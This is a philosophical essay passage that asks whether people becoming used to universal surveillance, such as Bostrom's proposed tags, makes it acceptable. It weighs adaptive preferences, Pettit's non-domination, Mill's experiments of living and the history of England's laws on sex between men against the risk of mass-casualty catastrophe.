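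Today's preferences about privacy are not a neutral standard for judging later ones. In an experiment with gift cards at a mall, shoppers valued anonymity much more if they started with it. People who have privacy now may overvalue it for the same reason, so a later generation that cares less about it has not necessarily lost anything.

It can also be disrespectful to tell contented people that their contentment doesn't count. According to Robeyns, Khader warns of three mistakes: treating a lack of options as a psychological problem, misunderstanding a trade-off, and failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A widow who accepts a camera to keep her flat may value privacy as much as ever. Robeyns also cites David Clark's conclusion that the evidence for adaptive preferences in poor countries is limited and hard to interpret.

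Nussbaum describes women who put up with bad conditions until a consciousness-raising programme, after which they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. She concludes that the programme changed what they wanted. But the women may have wanted clean water all along and only needed to learn that they could get it. This reading is more respectful, and it still gives a reason not to treat their earlier silence as consent.

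Respecting people therefore doesn't require taking every survey answer at face value, but it does mean favouring giving them information and options over deciding for them. Nussbaum's own approach aims at capability: people should be able to have something whether or not they choose to use it. Applied to privacy, this would let Mara take off her tag and her neighbour keep his on. Universal monitoring can't allow that choice, because a plotter would take off the tag too.

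### A kind watcher

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object to surveillance even if no one's preferences have shrunk. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that Roman thinkers considered a slave unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed. Even if a kind master never interferes, the slave still depends on the master staying kind. A free person, in the Roman view, could make a standard range of choices whatever other people wished. Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination, which roughly means not being at another's mercy.

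Getting used to the master does not change this. IEET's *Freedom* describes Pettit's argument against the view that people are free as long as nobody frustrates their desires. On that view, a prisoner could become free by coming to want whatever the warden wants, which is absurd.

*How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) applies this idea to mass surveillance and concludes that a state can dominate citizens just by being able to carry it out, even if it never does. On this view, a Panopticon would make people less free even if it were only on standby, or if its officers had behaved perfectly for thirty years. What people need to hide also depends on who is in power, so this is an answer to the claim that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. *Nothing to hide so nothing to fear?* recalls that the British foreign secretary William Hague made that claim after the Snowden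 disclosures.

The argument may be too broad, since any government with a police force could arrest anyone. Pettit answers that a government does not dominate citizens who control it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, replies that citizens strong enough to resist their government would also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Bostrom's panels of 100 randomly chosen citizens could have this problem, since a panel with the power to restrain the officers could also use that power against an unpopular neighbour.

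Simpson's objection is serious for anyone who wants to abolish domination completely. It matters less if domination comes in degrees, and Pettit does say that any amount of it reduces freedom to some degree. The question then is how much power a system adds and how much control people have over it. Tags would add a lot of power. Richards (2013), in *The Dangers of Surveillance*, warns that watchers can blackmail people, discriminate against them, or prosecute critics for offences unrelated to the purpose of the surveillance. An official with a complete recording of someone's life could probably find an offence.

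People who reject Pettit's theory can still have a similar worry, because a small yearly risk of abuse adds up. If a government has a 1% chance each year of starting to abuse the system, the chance that it does so within fifty years is about 40%.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", by which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear of intimidation or rebuke (Reidy 2016, *Faculty Book*). People who have fully adapted to surveillance might pass this test only because they have stopped being afraid, so it is better to ask whether they have reason to be afraid.

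### Reforms that began as crimes

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that societies need "experiments of living", because nobody is infallible and people discover better ways to live partly by trying them. Two legal scholars have made related arguments about surveillance.

Richards argues on moral grounds that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds, which requires "intellectual privacy" when they read, think and talk to people they trust. He also makes the empirical claim that surveillance pushes people towards "the mainstream and the boring". He admits that the proof is imperfect, but thinks the law should err on the side of free thought, as American courts do with free speech.

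Cohen (2013), in *What Privacy Is For*, starts from the idea that no self exists before culture shapes it. She argues that privacy gives people room to develop a critical view of their surroundings. Her main concern is companies that use surveillance to tailor what each person sees to their comfort level. She thinks democratic citizens need enough discomfort to want improvements, and she fears that people in such a society may lose that desire. If she is right, the contentment people report in surveys could be a symptom of the harm.

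This makes her theory hard to test. If distress shows that surveillance is harmful and contentment shows that it has harmed people more deeply, no survey could count in favour of surveillance. Simon similarly complains that such arguments rely on an idea of power, which he traces to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, that is so vague it can make almost any social force seem sinister. A better test would be to check whether people still read unpopular books, start odd clubs and try things that might fail, as the Chinese factory workers did behind their curtain.

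The history of homosexuality in England shows what such experiments can contribute. Sex between men was a crime in the 1950s, and men went to prison for it, but many had relationships anyway. When a government committee under John Wolfenden reviewed the law, its witnesses included Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had been to prison, and the eye surgeon Patrick Trevor-Roper and the museum director Carl Winter, who both gave evidence in confidence. In 1957 the committee recommended legalising private acts between consenting adults. Parliament did so for men aged 21 and over in 1967.

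Reform of the laws against sex between men depended partly on men who had broken them for years and could describe their lives. If the police have a 1% chance of catching an offender each year, about 90% of offenders will go ten years without being caught, but at 50% a year, only about one in a thousand will. If everyone had worn a surveillance tag, almost no such men would have been left to testify. Bostrom suggests limiting the system to acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, but that might not have protected them either, because sex between men could well have met that description in the 1950s.

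Protecting only reading and conversation would also have missed much of what these men needed to keep private. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, argues that intellectual privacy is too narrow a basis for policy and recommends limiting broad, indiscriminate surveillance instead.

Surveillance might sometimes speed up reform. If tags had revealed how many respectable men were breaking the law, the government might have repealed the law rather than imprison them all. Exposure could protect people this way when the practice is common, but it would protect a small minority less. Privacy has also delayed some moral progress by hiding violence within families, whose victims had reason to want more people to know about it.

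A system that could recognise only weapons would not interfere with most moral experiments. The loss would then come mainly from the risk of somebody widening the search, so this argument depends partly on how well people can control the operator.

### Weighing the losses against mass death

Even if these losses are real, preventing enough deaths could outweigh them. Dead people have no privacy, no freedom and no chance to change their minds. Mill's own principle allows a society to stop people from harming others, so it does not give anyone a right to build a weapon in private.

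A rough calculation shows how much the expected gain from monitoring depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 15% of eight billion people, or 1.2 billion, and shorten each victim's life by 40 years. The last column shows the expected gain per person living under the monitoring.

| Reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved per year | Gain per monitored person, per year |
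|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 120 million | 219 days of life |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 2.2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 32 minutes |

In the first row, almost any loss of privacy would be worth accepting. In the last, monitoring would not be worth it if people valued a year of unobserved conversation at more than half an hour of life. The middle row is a harder choice. Some philosophers would object to adding up small losses across billions of people and weighing the total against deaths, and their objection would strengthen the case for monitoring. Counting the people who would never be born if humanity died out would strengthen it further.

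The calculation also has to include the risk of tyranny. A regime that made eight billion lives a fifth worse for fifty years would do as much harm as losing 80 billion years of life, compared with 48 billion for the catastrophe. In the middle row, monitoring would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such a regime by more than 6 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely. Knowing how people feel about their tags would not improve the estimates, since contented people are no less likely to face a catastrophe or a coup.

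Cohen leaves open whether national security could justify some heightened surveillance, but adds that "in for a penny should not mean in for a pound". Richards opposes letting a government record all internet activity without authorisation, and wants courts to approve surveillance first. Neither wrote about a danger as large as the one Bostrom describes. If such a danger were real and narrower measures could not contain it, universal monitoring could be justified even if people hated it. It would stop being justified once the danger passed, but people who no longer noticed their tags might not think to ask whether it had.

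### When adaptation would count in a system's favour

A system cannot be justified just because people have got used to it, since an operator could then make almost anything acceptable by introducing it slowly. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that repeated small intrusions already have a similar effect in law. They lead people to resign themselves to being watched, and because the law defines privacy violations partly by what people expect, the next intrusion is less likely to count as one.

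Adaptation would be better evidence if the system met these conditions:

- **People know what they are endorsing.** They have heard about the errors and abuses, and can give their opinion without anyone tracing it to them. Richards considers any domestic surveillance programme illegitimate if its very existence is secret. Chinese students' support for state monitoring fell when they read about repression, though most of it survived, and a system should have to pass that kind of test in public.
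- **They can reverse it.** The system could expire every few years unless voters renew it, and the operator could be barred from monitoring the campaign against renewal. The best proof would be a part of the system that the public had voted to shut down and that had stayed shut.
- **Dissent still occurs.** Few people protest against smoke alarms, so a lack of protest against the tags would not prove much. But there should still be unpopular movements, hostile journalists and people who live in ways their neighbours dislike.
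- **The people it treats worst also accept it.** A survey average could hide the farmer or chemistry student whom officers keep questioning by mistake.

These conditions could conflict with security. A plotter could hide in a campaign that the operator is not allowed to monitor, and an attacker could plan around an expiry date. A government could reduce the first problem with independent inspectors who look only for weapons, and the second by removing the system in stages. If it says the danger is too great for any of this, it is justifying the surveillance by the danger, and people's comfort adds little to its case.

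Monitoring in high-risk laboratories could meet the conditions much more easily than tagging everyone. Staff would still know what life is like without monitoring, and they could complain to a union or quit. If most of them still supported the monitoring after ten years, including those whom inspectors had wrongly accused, that would be a good reason to think it acceptable.
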